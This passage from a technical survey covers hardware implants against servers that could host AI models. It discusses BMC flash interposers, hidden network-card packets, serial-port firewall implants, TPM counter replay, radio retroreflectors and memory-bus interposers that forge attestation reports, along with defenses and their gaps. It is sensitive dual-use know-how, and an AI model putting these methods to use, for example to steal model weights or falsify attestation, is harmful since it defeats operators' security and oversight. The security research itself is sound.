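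*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference talk on BMC security, points out that the BMC starts before any of the server's main firmware. Administrators use it to control the power, see the screen, type commands and start the machine from a virtual drive. An attacker who controls the BMC can do the same. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks doesn't help, because neither changes the BMC's flash.

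Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* tests the BMC's access to main memory on an HPE server whose BMC ran altered firmware. The researchers installed the firmware through a flaw in the BMC's web server and needed no implant. They then inserted their own code into the running Linux kernel in 2 minutes and 38 seconds, without knowing beforehand where in memory the kernel was. They could read memory at about 1 megabyte per second, so copying a terabyte would take around 12 days. Newer machines may resist this attack better. Moore notes that the server's settings can restrict which memory a PCIe device can reach, and that the AST2600, a recent BMC chip, is harder to use in this way.

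The BMC also has a network path out of the building, through either its own port or one it shares with the server. If it shares the server's port, its traffic passes through a switch whose access rules were written for the server.

Finally, the BMC's firmware is easy to reach. A flash bus runs at 100 MHz or less, slow enough for cheap electronics to follow, whereas a PCIe 5.0 lane carries 32 billion bits per second. Flash chips are standard parts with public datasheets. Light Blue Touchpaper found that Supermicro's firmware download contained raw processor code and was exactly 32 MiB, a common size for a flash chip. This suggests that the factory copies the file to the chip unchanged, so an attacker could study the chip's contents without owning the server.

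### Hudson's implant on one flash wire

In December 2018, security researcher Trammell Hudson presented a working implant for a Supermicro BMC. *Modchips of the State* (Hudson, 2018) describes how data from the flash chip passes through a tiny resistor on its way to the BMC. Hudson replaced the resistor with a connection to a small programmable chip. His device was larger than the resistor, but he argued that a custom chip could fit inside the same package.

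Of the flash chip's six connections, Hudson's implant had only part of one. It drew its power from the data signal, worked out the clock speed from the shortest pulses, and had to recognize from the passing data which part of the flash the BMC was reading. It could also change bits in only one direction: by disconnecting the wire, it turned a 1 into a 0. If f is a bit from the flash and a is the implant's bit, the BMC receives

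received bit = f ∧ a

which is 1 only if both are 1. This makes random-looking data almost impossible to turn into something useful. Each bit of an arbitrary message fits over a random bit with probability 3/4, so a 100-byte script would fit with probability (3/4)⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Blank flash, however, consists entirely of 1s, and over blank flash the implant can write anything.

Most of the BMC's flash was unsuitable because the operating system was compressed, which makes data look random, and some BMC chips check a signature on the bootloader. But the area that holds the operator's settings was mostly blank. The implant replaced a network configuration file there with a short script, which the BMC ran while starting up. The script only printed a message, which proved that Hudson's code had run.

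The implant was unreliable. Hudson gave his live demonstration in an emulator, where the attack worked about half the time. He told the audience that it worked about one time in eight on real hardware, but his write-up later corrected this to one in 80. If each restart is an independent trial, an attacker would need about 55 restarts for an even chance of success, and a BMC in a data center may run for months without one. Hudson blamed his limited knowledge of electronics, a limitation an intelligence service would not have. A failed attempt did not usually crash the BMC, so failures would not reveal the implant.

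Hudson said someone with the board in front of them could swap the resistor in seconds. He thought an attacker would do better to intercept a shipment than to corrupt a factory, since a factory seldom knows which customer will receive a board.

An auditor who reads out the flash chip finds nothing wrong because nothing in the chip has changed. The implant alters data only on its way to the BMC, and only when the reads match the BMC's pattern, which differs from the pattern of an auditor's reading device. Replacing the flash chip leaves the implant in place. Even a recording of the bus during startup shows correct data if the probe is on the flash side of the resistor. The auditor would have to measure at the BMC's contacts, which are underneath the BMC. An audience member suggested measuring the voltage across the resistor instead, and Hudson agreed that this voltage would sometimes change.

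Settings legitimately differ between machines, so the manufacturer cannot sign them or publish one known-good hash. An attestation report that covers only the signed firmware would be correct even on a server with Hudson's implant.

Hudson also found an easier route on a server board from another large manufacturer, where a serial connection gave full control of the BMC without a password. An implant there would not need precise timing, and signed firmware would not stop it.

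### Oberli's hidden packets

*The Tao of Hardware*, a paper for the Black Hat security conference, argues that even a very simple implant can often undermine a whole system by exploiting one small point of implicit trust. The management bus is such a point on many server boards, because the network card executes commands from any device connected to the bus.

In Kudelski Security's *Build Your Own Hardware Implant* (2018), Nicolas Oberli had no server board with a BMC, so he tested on an ordinary PCIe network card with an Intel chip that several server boards also use. BMCs can send and receive their own network traffic through this chip over a two-wire management bus. Oberli changed the card's stored configuration to enable the bus, then connected a small hobbyist device in place of the BMC.

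The device sent packets through the card to another computer, but a program set to record all traffic on the host computer did not detect them. Oberli could also divert selected incoming packets to the device alone, or copy them to the device while the host received them as usual. In one test, the device captured a network management query, including the access string that serves as its password, and the host answered normally.

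Kudelski Security acknowledged that the bus could deliver only about 100 kilobits per second, far too little to inspect all of a server's traffic. The device could capture packets arriving from the network but not those the host sent, and it could not reach the host's operating system. Hackaday described the hardware as a way to learn how an implant might work, not as a practical attack. Newer servers often connect the BMC to the network card through a faster interface with about ten signals, which makes an implant harder to attach.

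At 100 kilobits per second, sending a terabyte of model weights would take about two and a half years. A more realistic use is as a hidden command channel for malicious software elsewhere in the machine. Software on the host cannot see the packets, but they pass through the switch outside, so an operator who records traffic there might find them. Attestation might reveal Oberli's change if the card's reference values cover its stored configuration, but not on a board that already has the bus enabled, because no change would be needed.

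Current management buses have a similar weakness. Moore reports that the BMCs in his study accept any device on the bus as genuine and let it describe itself. An implant could therefore describe itself as an ordinary component.

### Elkins's firewall implant

Monta Elkins, a researcher at the security company Foxguard, built an implant for a Cisco ASA 5505 firewall, mainly to show how little one could cost. He used a $150 soldering tool, a $40 microscope and some $2 chips, according to a Wired report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (2019). TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200* adds that he took the chip from a small hobbyist circuit board.

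Elkins soldered the 5-by-5-millimeter chip next to the firewall's serial port. Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019) explains that when the firewall starts, the chip imitates an administrator who has plugged a computer into that port. It triggers the password recovery feature and creates a new administrator account. An attacker can then log in remotely and switch off the firewall's protections.

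The firewall's firmware stays genuine and works as designed, so even perfect attestation of the firmware would not detect the chip. The new account might reveal the implant, but deleting the account would leave the chip in place. Sophos News suggests that an owner might have to disable the serial port or remove the chip.

The $200 covers only tools and parts, not the cost of getting hold of the firewall, which would probably be far greater for a well-guarded target. Elkins also had to solder each device by hand, and his chip could do only one thing, unlike the NSA's far more expensive FIREWALK.

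### Old flash contents in new laptops

Encrypting the flash would defeat Hudson's method, since an implant cannot write a meaningful script into data it cannot decrypt, but it would not prevent replay. In *Hello Again*, a paper for a security conference in November 2026, Werling, Prein and colleagues studied computers in which the TPM is a program inside the processor package. Such a TPM keeps its long-term state, including a count of wrong PIN attempts, encrypted in the same external flash chip as the firmware. Someone who could restore an old copy of that state could reset the count and keep guessing the PIN.

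Some flash chips contain a counter that can only go up, which lets the processor detect outdated data. After a wrong PIN, the processor saves its new state and increases the chip's counter from c to c + 1. At the next start, the processor rejects an old copy of the state because it still contains c. The chip signs its counter value with a secret key that it shares with the processor.

The researchers removed the flash chip from an HP laptop with an AMD processor and put an interposer, whose controller cost about $5, between the chip and the board. The interposer blocked each command to increase the counter and returned a false confirmation, so the counter stayed at c. AMD's design did not read the counter back, so it did not detect this, and the old state remained valid.

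The attack on a Framework laptop with an Intel processor used a different flaw, in which a brief drop in supply voltage made Winbond flash chips reveal a session key. Intel's design reused this key at every start, so once it was stolen, the interposer could keep signing false counter values.

Without the attack, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take 69 days, because Windows's documented limit is one guess every ten minutes. The interposer allowed 4.14 guesses per minute in a run of 236 guesses that ended with the correct PIN, from which the researchers calculated that trying every PIN would take about 40 hours. The method also defeated BitLocker, Windows's built-in disk encryption, when a PIN protected it. A six-digit PIN would take at most 20 days instead of 19 years.

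Werling and colleagues tested nine laptops and desktops but no servers. On two AMD desktops without a protected counter, they needed no interposer and could simply rewrite the flash with an old copy. None of the manufacturers has committed to fixing the underlying flaws, though Microsoft plans to raise its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits. AMD could probably fix its flaw in firmware by checking the counter after each increase.

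The PIN attack matters little for data center servers, many of which use a separate TPM chip that keeps its state internally. It also did not extract an attestation key or falsify a measurement. But any root of trust that keeps its state in external flash has the same general weakness, because it depends on a bus that someone can interrupt, even if it encrypts and signs everything it writes. If a server relied on a counter stored this way to reject outdated firmware, an attacker could make it accept an old version with known flaws. The researchers found no product that used the counters for this purpose.

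The experiment also weakens the argument that such interposers are too hard to build. The team's first board could not keep up with the Framework laptop's flash bus, but a simplified second version could.

### The gap between checking and using

Secure boot is the obvious reply to an implant that alters firmware. The BMC checks a manufacturer's signature before running the code and refuses to start if the check fails. However, a BMC that reads its flash twice is as exposed here as it is when it hashes its firmware for attestation. Wood (2018), in *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, describes the double read as a common flaw, which an interposer can exploit:

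first read: F → signature valid
second read: F′ → the BMC runs F′

Here F is the genuine firmware and F′ is the altered version. Measuring the first read gives Hash(F), the value the verifier expects. The attestation key signs this value, and the report is wrong about the running code even though the root of trust works correctly.

Wood, who worked for the security consultancy NCC Group, wrote that the firm had built tools to carry out this attack. He did not name the devices or give a success rate, so his claim is harder to assess than Hudson's. Still, the principle is simple, and the attack fails only if the design avoids the second read.

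Designs that read a BMC's firmware twice do so because the firmware may fill 32 MiB, much more than the memory inside the BMC chip can hold. Some chips also run code directly from flash, so every instruction they fetch is another unchecked read.

TPM Genie, another NCC Group tool, targets the record of firmware measurements rather than the firmware itself. Hudson explains that it sits between the main processor and a separate TPM chip and intercepts the measurements sent to the TPM's registers. Because the TPM does not authenticate these messages, an attacker could run altered firmware and have TPM Genie send the hash of the genuine version, which the TPM would then sign.

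### Secure boot and flash-guarding chips

Copying the firmware before checking it prevents the double read. A small program in the BMC's permanent memory copies the first stage of firmware into memory inside the chip, verifies the copy's signature and runs that copy. This stage then sets up the larger external memory and loads the remaining stages into it the same way. An interposer on the flash bus can still alter the data during copying, but the altered copy then fails the signature check. These larger stages remain exposed to an interposer on the external memory bus, which is much faster and harder to attack.

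Other designs add a separate root of trust. Hudson quotes Yigal Edery, a manager in Microsoft's Azure security team, describing BMCs as typically having "no protection, no detection and no recovery". Microsoft's Cerberus is a security chip that sits between a processor or BMC and its flash. It checks the firmware before allowing the processor to start, then blocks unauthorized writes. Intel's Platform Firmware Resilience (PFR) uses a programmable chip on the server board for a similar job. This chip can also restore a good copy of the firmware and filter some traffic on management buses.

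These guard chips work well against an intruder who rewrites the flash over the network, but an implant may evade them. If the implant is between the guard and the BMC, the guard reads genuine data while the BMC receives altered data. An implant between the guard and the flash could pass the genuine version during the guard's check and alter a later read. In both cases the BMC also needs its own secure boot to verify a copy of the firmware held inside the BMC.

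Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers build into their own processors, GPUs or BMCs. No exposed wire connects it to the rest of the chip, so a device like TPM Genie cannot intercept the traffic between them. Caliptra protects its own firmware from a double read by loading it into internal memory before verifying it. But it does not guard the flash bus, and the rest of the chip's firmware is safe from a double read only if the chipmaker also copies that firmware before checking it.

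The table shows, for each protection, which attacks should still work on a server that has only that protection. These results are inferred from how the attacks work, because none of the researchers tested their devices against all of these defenses.

| Attack | BMC secure boot that reads flash twice | BMC secure boot on an internal copy | Cerberus or PFR | Caliptra in the BMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
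| Script in the unsigned settings area | Works | Works | Works unless the guard also restricts settings and the implant cannot bypass it | Works |
| Firmware altered on the second read | Works | Stopped | Can work, depending on the implant's position | Stopped if the BMC copies all code before checking it |
| Hidden packets through the network card | Works | Works | Probably works | Works |
| False administrator on a serial port | Works | Works | Works | Works |
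| Replay of a processor's TPM state | Works | Works | Probably works | Works |

Hudson confirmed the first entry when a questioner asked about signed firmware. He said his attack would work just as well against a signed BMC because the settings area has to stay writable. A manufacturer could stop the attack by treating settings as data and never running them as a script. The last three attacks need separate fixes, such as authenticated management commands, a locked serial port and a checked counter.

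No public survey appears to count how many servers sold in 2025 and 2026 have these protections switched on. Secure boot, at least, has become more common. In 2018 Wood reported that HP had introduced it with iLO 5, the fifth generation of its BMC, and that ASPEED's widely used BMCs lacked it. ASPEED's later AST2600 supports it, but the board's manufacturer has to install keys and enable it. Secure boot can also have flaws. Synacktiv mentions an iLO 5 bypass that researchers presented in 2018.

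Older machines remain in use. Moore lists 14,579 HPE controllers for which he had an administrator's password hash. About 54% were iLO 4, which predates HPE's secure boot, and 45% were iLO 5 or 6. The sample probably overstates the share of old and poorly configured machines, and a new AI cluster would contain few of them. Moore also found that replacing a BMC's firmware was difficult even with full control of its software, which suggests that signature checks on recent models stop some attacks.

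Cerberus and PFR are most likely to be in the servers of large cloud companies and in higher-end commercial models. Caliptra is too recent to be in most servers delivered in 2025, because a new chip takes several years to design. A buyer also cannot tell from "secure boot" on a specification sheet whether the BMC reads its flash once or twice.

Unsigned settings, which Hudson exploited in 2018, are still a weakness. Moore found a BMC that accepts an unsigned archive of settings and runs a file from it at startup. The flaw affected about four generations of the product, and a reset did not remove the file.

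## Laboratory tests of passive radio implants

A retroreflector interferes with a machine even less than Hudson's implant on the flash wire did. It changes no data, and it gives off a signal only when someone aims a radio beam at it. It has no firmware to hash, no key and no address on any bus, so a verifier cannot challenge it.

### How a reflection carries data

The simplest design consists of one transistor and a short antenna, which can be a length of the cable's metal shielding. The transistor's control contact connects to the data wire, and its other two contacts connect to the two halves of the antenna. The transistor conducts and joins the halves when the wire carries a 1, and separates them when it carries a 0.

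The share of the incoming wave that the antenna reflects depends on the reflection coefficient

Γ = (Z_load − Z*_ant) / (Z_load + Z_ant)

where Z_ant is the antenna's impedance (its opposition to alternating current), Z_load is the transistor's impedance, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. If the two match, Γ is 0 and the antenna reflects nothing. If the transistor acts as an open switch, Z_load is very large and Γ approaches 1. Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecthernet*, explain that real implants never reach either extreme, because nobody designed the cable shielding to be an antenna. The attacker only needs two values of Γ that a receiver can tell apart.

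The result resembles AM radio:

reflected signal(t) = data(t) × beam(t).

With a retroreflector, an attacker can get a stronger signal by using a stronger beam, whereas ordinary electronic eavesdropping depends on whatever the device radiates.

### The Great Seal bug and the NSA's versions

In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in his residence until 1952, when American technicians found inside it a listening device with no battery or wires. The device was a hollow metal chamber with a thin membrane, attached to an antenna. Voices moved the membrane, which changed how the antenna reflected a radio beam sent from outside.

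*RadEar* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering speech through walls and from up to 8 meters away, using a tag that fits on a one-inch circuit board. The tag replies at a different frequency from the radio beam aimed at it, so the beam doesn't drown out the much weaker reply.

The leaked NSA catalog describes devices that apply the principle to computers. RAGEMASTER goes in a monitor cable and leaks the picture, SURLYSPAWN goes in a keyboard cable and leaks keystrokes, and LOUDAUTO picks up conversation in a room. No specimen of these devices is public either, but outside researchers have since confirmed that the principle works.

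### Keyboards, monitors and a private key

Michael Ossmann, a radio hardware designer, rebuilt several of these implants for the NSA Playset, a project to recreate the catalog's tools from open designs. The abstract of his August 2014 talk, DEF CON's *The NSA Playset* (2014), describes the talk as the first public demonstration of the technique and offers assembled units to the audience. According to Schneier on Security's *Building Retro Reflectors*, the implants were little more than a tiny transistor and a 2-centimeter wire. Ossmann's receiver was the HackRF, a radio he designed that leaves most signal processing to a computer.

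He read keystrokes from a keyboard with an old PS/2 plug, which sends only about 17,000 bits per second. Granier and colleagues list a 1.5-megabit USB link and an analog monitor cable among his other targets. His work showed that a hobbyist could build such a device, but did not establish its range or speed.

In *A Feasibility Study of Radio-frequency Retroreflector Attack*, Wakabayashi, Maruyama and colleagues (2018) measured those limits with about $5,000 of equipment. They put a transistor in a one-meter coaxial cable and fed it test signals. They could read a signal of 2 megabits per second from 10 meters away, with 2 of 31 bits wrong, but detected nothing at 11 meters. From one meter away, they could read 10 megabits per second but not 20. They did not combine the highest speed with the longest distance.

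The researchers had more difficulty eavesdropping on a real USB keyboard. They decoded 96 of 97 characters at 1.5 meters but none at 2 meters, and they had to find the right frequency and antenna position by trial and error. The keyboard did not work until they added a resistor to the implant. A badly made retroreflector could therefore cause a fault that leads a technician to find it, even though attestation cannot detect it.

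In *Electromagnetic Information Extortion from Electronic Devices Using Interceptor and Its Countermeasure*, Kinugawa, Fujimoto and Hayashi extended the range with a stronger beam of up to 10 watts. They positioned their antennas so that little of the beam went straight into the receiver. From 5 meters away, they recovered data from a USB keyboard, legible words from a monitor and test tones from a smart speaker's microphone. They could not recover these signals without the implant and the beam.

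They also attached an implant to the power supply of a chip running RSA, a common public-key algorithm. Squaring and multiplication drew different amounts of power, so they could read the private key from the reflection bit by bit, again from 5 meters. In principle, an attestation key could leak in the same way. However, the test chip ran at only 2.5 MHz and used a key with a repeating pattern that made the bits easy to follow. Security chips usually include defenses against power analysis, and the researchers did not test one.

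### A network cable in 2026

The fastest published attack is on 100-megabit Ethernet, which sends 125 million symbols per second. The Ethernet signal has three voltage levels, which a single-transistor implant would misread. Granier and colleagues used two diodes facing in opposite directions, which respond only to whether the voltages on a pair of wires are equal or different. That is enough to recover the data, because the standard encodes a 1 as a change of level and a 0 as no change.

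In an office, with a clear line of sight and a beam of only 20 milliwatts, fewer than 10% of the bits received at 3 meters were wrong. In a chamber that absorbs stray reflections, the team recovered a packet with readable addresses and contents from 4 meters, with about 1% of its bits wrong. They had flooded the cable with test messages of known content, which made errors easy to identify. The receiver's memory filled up in about 2 milliseconds, so it recorded short samples rather than a continuous stream.

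Error rates matter most for short secrets. If 1% of bits are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a 256-bit key arrives intact is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. If 10% are wrong, the chance is practically zero. An attacker who intercepts the same key many times has a much better chance of recovering it by comparing the copies.

Gigabit Ethernet uses all four pairs of wires in a cable. In an unshielded cable, the implant would use wires from the pairs that 100-megabit Ethernet doesn't need as its antenna, which would force the connection down to that speed. Software at either end can detect this drop, so an operator who already records link speeds can check for it at little extra expense.

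### Distance and shielding

The reflected signal weakens quickly with distance because the beam spreads out on its way to the implant and the reflection spreads out again on its way back. If the attacker uses the same kind of antenna to send and receive, the radar equation gives the received power:

P_received = P_sent G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

Here G is the antenna's gain (how tightly it focuses the beam), λ is the wavelength, σ describes how strongly the implant reflects, and R is the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the received power by a factor of 16. To repeat the office test at 6 meters instead of 3, the attacker would need to transmit 320 milliwatts instead of 20.

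Shielding also acts twice. If a metal enclosure weakens a wave by a factor A each time the wave passes through it, the received power falls by A². Shielding of 20 decibels means A = 100, and 40 decibels means A = 10,000. Starting from the office test and keeping everything else the same, the attacker would need these beam powers:

| Distance | No shielding | 20 decibels each way | 40 decibels each way |
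|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.02 W | 200 W | 2 MW |
| 10 m | 2.5 W | 25 kW | 250 MW |
| 30 m | 200 W | 2 MW | 20 GW |

The last figure is roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. An antenna with ten times the gain would reduce the required power by a factor of 100, but only to 200 megawatts. Without shielding, the 10-watt beam that Kinugawa and colleagues used could match the office result from about 14 meters.

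More power also strengthens reflections from walls and furniture, which are usually far stronger than the implant's and can overwhelm the receiver. Metal racks would probably make this worse. Focusing the beam might help. In *Radio-Frequency Retroreflector Attacks*, Granier and Sarrazin report a gain of about 15 decibels over a simple antenna when they focused on a transmitter behind 50 centimeters of scattering material. If the same gain applied once to an implant's reflection, it would extend the range about 2.4 times.

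A shield may be much weaker than the table suggests if unprotected cables run through it. Kinugawa and colleagues note that an attacker could send the wave along a power or communication line, where it weakens less than in air and might get past the shield. The operator therefore needs filters on every wire that enters the enclosure.

### Which lines in a data center are worth tapping

The links that carry data between GPUs are far faster than anything in these experiments. A single PCIe 5.0 lane sends 256 times as many symbols per second as the Ethernet cable. A receiver that captures a faster signal also takes in proportionally more noise, so with the same beam the range would shrink by a factor of 256^(1/4), or 4, from 3 meters in the office to 75 centimeters.

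The assumptions behind this estimate favor the attacker. The beams in these tests were below 1 GHz, and a signal this fast would need a beam of tens of gigahertz. Even a tiny transistor could distort the signal on such a wire and cause errors. A GPU usually has 16 PCIe lanes, so one implant would capture only part of the traffic, and most of the wiring is inside a metal chassis. On the public evidence, reading GPU links with a retroreflector looks impractical, but a state may have better equipment than a university, and nobody has published a test on a server.

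Some slower lines are within the speeds that researchers have tested, or close to them:

| Line | Typical speed | What a tap could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's USB keyboard | 1.5 Mbit/s | Passwords and commands |
| BMC's serial console | About 0.1 Mbit/s | Login sessions and startup messages |
| Bus to a separate TPM chip | Tens of Mbit/s | A disk encryption key at startup, if the software sends it unencrypted |
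| BMC's flash bus | Up to about 100 Mbit/s per wire | Stored settings, possibly including password hashes |
| BMC's network cable | 100 Mbit/s or 1 Gbit/s | Administrators' traffic, much of it encrypted |

The keyboard is probably the best target. Two of the teams read one, and a keyboard may sit in an ordinary office with no metal cabinet around it. A stolen password could give access to thousands of servers without any change to their firmware, although it would be much less useful if logging in also required a physical security key. The TPM bus is less convenient because the encryption key crosses it only when the server starts, and the radio beam has to be on at that moment.

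### Radio sweeps

A conventional sweep for hidden bugs searches for transmitters, so it finds nothing if the attacker's beam is off. Another common tool, the nonlinear junction detector, finds hidden semiconductors by the way they distort a radio signal. It works on a wall or a picture frame but not on a server, which is full of semiconductors. The radio tests that manufacturers run before shipping would probably miss a retroreflector too. Kinugawa and colleagues point out that these tests measure a device's emissions and its resistance to interference separately, but a retroreflector shows up only when someone illuminates it and listens at the same time.

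An inspector can look for an implant by aiming radio waves at a device and checking the reflection. When Kinugawa and colleagues did this to a monitor cable containing an implant, they detected a signal near 542 MHz that repeated 60 times per second, the monitor's refresh rate. An inspector has the advantage of working at close range, because the reflection is 10,000 times stronger at 30 centimeters than at 3 meters. But the inspector has to find a frequency at which the implant responds, and needs a clean device for comparison. The researchers suggest buying boards from several assemblers, assuming that an attacker would not have tampered with all of them. They did not report how often their method misses an implant or raises a false alarm.

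A modulated reflection does not prove to an inspector that a device contains an implant, so false alarms could be common. In *Injected and Leaked*, Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that a radio beam can make unmodified devices leak information, because amplifiers and power converters mix their own signals with the beam. They recovered intelligible headphone audio from up to 30 meters away. Their method targets slow analog signals, mostly below 20 kHz, so on a server it might reveal changes in power use but not the data on a bus.

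Watching for the beam avoids this problem. The beam reaches the racks after a single trip, so a receiver there gets a far stronger signal than the attacker gets back. The receiver has to run all the time because the attacker may switch the beam on for only a few seconds. Kinugawa and colleagues acknowledge that covering a wide range of frequencies is difficult, and suggest concentrating on those that enter a device most easily. Detecting the beam should be easier in a shielded room, where fewer outside signals can hide it. Operators can also replace copper network cables with optical fiber, which carries no electrical signal for a retroreflector to pick up.

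## Laboratory attacks through interposers on memory modules

A memory bus is far too fast for the retroreflectors in published tests, but a device in the memory slot connects directly to its wires. Between December 2024 and October 2025, researchers published four attacks that broke trusted execution environments by inserting an interposer in the slot or altering the memory module. The attacks cover DDR4 server memory and its faster successor, DDR5. None had to defeat a check of the module's identity, because memory modules have no keys.

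| Attack | Target | Physical access | Cost of parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Once, to rewrite a chip on the module | About $10 | Broken attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Once, to fit a small board | Under €50 | Data from SGX in plaintext; a valid report for a virtual machine with a back door |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Throughout the attack | Under $1,000 | An attestation key in under 45 minutes |
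| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Throughout the attack | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key in about 15 minutes; other signing keys on AMD |

The prices leave out skilled labor and the cost of reaching a guarded server.

### Two addresses for one memory cell

The small unsigned chip on a memory module also stores the module's size, which the server's firmware reads at startup. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, rewrote it so that a module appeared larger than it was. SecurityWeek put the cost of the equipment at $10. The processor then used addresses for which the module had no cells, and the module ignored the part of the address that it could not use. In simplified form,

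cell(a) = a mod S

where a is the address and S is the module's true size. If a 32-gigabyte module appears to hold 64, the addresses at 5 and 37 gigabytes reach the same cell. This is called aliasing.

SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine's memory from the host's software by checking the address used for each access, not the memory cell it reaches. An attacker who controls that software can therefore reach a protected cell through its second address. The cell contains only ciphertext, but the researchers' talk abstract, *When Memory Lies*, explains that the attacker can corrupt the ciphertext, or save a copy and restore it later. Because SEV-SNP does not enforce freshness, the processor decrypts the old copy as if it were current. The researchers used this to break SEV-SNP's attestation.

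The attacker needs physical access to the module only once. Kaspersky's *BadRAM* notes that every later stage can run remotely. Some modules don't require physical access at all. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) reports that manufacturers sometimes leave the chip unlocked to support features such as colored lights on gaming memory, which lets software with administrator rights rewrite it.

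AMD responded with firmware updates for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors that detect such modules. Intel's TDX appeared to have a similar check already. Firmware can test for aliases at startup, for example by writing a value to one address and checking whether it also appears at another.

Battering RAM gets past a startup test for aliases by creating them afterwards. It uses a board that sits between the memory module and its slot. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* describes how a cheap microcontroller on the board can ground two of the address wires, so that two addresses differing only in the bits on those wires reach the same memory cell. If the microcontroller leaves the wires alone during startup, the test finds no aliases. KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work, said the board showed that the underlying hardware was exposed despite the software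 fixes for BadRAM.

On SGX, the researchers copied ciphertext from a victim's protected program into one of their own, and the processor decrypted it for them. On SEV-SNP, AMD's security processor hashes a virtual machine when it starts and keeps the encrypted hash in memory. The researchers saved the encrypted hash of a legitimate virtual machine and put it back while one with a back door was starting. According to Keysight (2025), the security processor found a valid hash and attested the altered virtual machine as genuine. The result resembles the double read of a BMC's flash.

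### Recognizing encrypted data

WireTap's interposer changes nothing on the bus and sees only ciphertext. It can still reveal secrets because the encryption is deterministic:

C = Enc(K, a, p)

Here C is the ciphertext, K a key inside the processor, a the address and p the data. If the key and address stay the same, equal data produces equal ciphertext. In 2022, *SecDDR*, a proposal for protecting memory, had already described this weakness in AES-XTS, the industry's standard method of memory encryption.

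An observer cannot decrypt a ciphertext but can recognize it when it appears again. If a program stores only 0 or 1 at some address, only two ciphertexts ever appear there, and an observer who learns which is which can read every later value. A random 128-bit value would require a dictionary with 2¹²⁸ entries, so the method works only when the set of possible values is small.

Intel's earlier SGX design for PCs varied the encryption with every write, which prevented this. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used an interposer against that design and had to rely on memory addresses alone, which revealed a program's pattern of memory use. When Intel moved SGX to servers, it gave up the stronger encryption to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

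### From a signing nonce to a private key

The WireTap researchers applied their dictionary to ECDSA, the signature algorithm behind Intel's attestation. Each ECDSA signature requires a new random number, also called a nonce. Unlike the nonce in a verifier's challenge, this one must stay secret. If d is the private key, u the signing nonce and h the hash of the message, the signer computes

s = u⁻¹(h + r·d) mod q

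where q is a fixed public number and r is a number calculated from u. The signature consists of r and s, and anyone who has the message can calculate h. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, u and d. An attacker who learns u can solve it:

d = (s·u − h)·r⁻¹ mod q.

As a toy example, let q = 23, h = 5, r = 7 and s = 18. If u = 4 leaks, then s·u − h = 67. The inverse of r is 10, because 7 × 10 = 70 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. So d is the remainder when 67 × 10 = 670 is divided by 23, which is 3. Real keys have about 256 bits, but the calculation is just as easy for a computer.

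A 256-bit nonce has too many possible values for a dictionary, but programs process it in small pieces. To sign, a program multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by the nonce, u. It saves time by splitting u into groups of bits and looking up each group in a table of precomputed points. With four-bit groups, the table has 16 entries and the program makes 64 lookups. Each lookup moves one of 16 known values through memory, so its ciphertext reveals four bits of u. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered an Intel key this way from a single signing operation. The attack works even if the signing code takes the same time for every key, a common precaution, because the looked-up value still crosses the bus.

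SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the researchers built their interposer from second-hand electronics. They tested forged reports on several blockchain networks that admit any computer with a valid attestation. One was Secret Network's test network; Secret Network promises to keep its users' data private. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, this test network accepted the forged report and sent the researchers its secret seed.

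### TEE.fail on DDR5 servers

WireTap and Battering RAM do not directly apply to DDR5, the memory used in newer servers. TEE.fail, by several of the same researchers as WireTap, showed that interposer attacks can work on DDR5 too. Chuang and colleagues tested a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server and an AMD server with Zen 5 processors. They put the cost of earlier interposer setups at around $170,000 and built theirs for less than $1,000, partly by using outdated logic analyzers, instruments that record digital signals.

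The interposer could monitor only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs at least 16 before TDX will run. The researchers therefore changed the operating system's kernel to send the data they wanted through that channel, and forced that data out of the processor's caches and onto the bus. An outside attacker would need to get into the building and take control of the server's software, but a dishonest operator already has both kinds of access.

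The forum post gives a duration of about 15 minutes, while an Ars Technica article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes. Both figures probably exclude preparation, but either duration would fit within a maintenance visit.

### Forged CPU reports and borrowed GPU reports

The TEE.fail researchers extracted Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, or PCK. Each Intel server has its own PCK, for which Intel issues a certificate. The server uses the PCK to certify the attestation key that signs its reports. With a stolen PCK, the researchers could certify an attestation key of their own:

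Intel's root key → stolen PCK → researchers' attestation key → any report they like.

The server had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level, so an operator could not have prevented the theft by installing patches. The forum post mentions a forged TDX report that passed Intel's standard verification despite its nonsensical measurements. A careful customer would also compare the measurements with known-good values, but the attacker can copy those values into the report.

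Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor. They did not extract AMD's attestation key, which AMD keeps out of main memory. Zen 5 processors have a feature that stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, but the ciphertext still crosses the memory bus.

The GPU attack needed no Nvidia key. A customer who rents a protected virtual machine with a GPU receives two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. In simplified form, these are

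s₁ = Sign(CPU key, n ‖ virtual machine's measurement)
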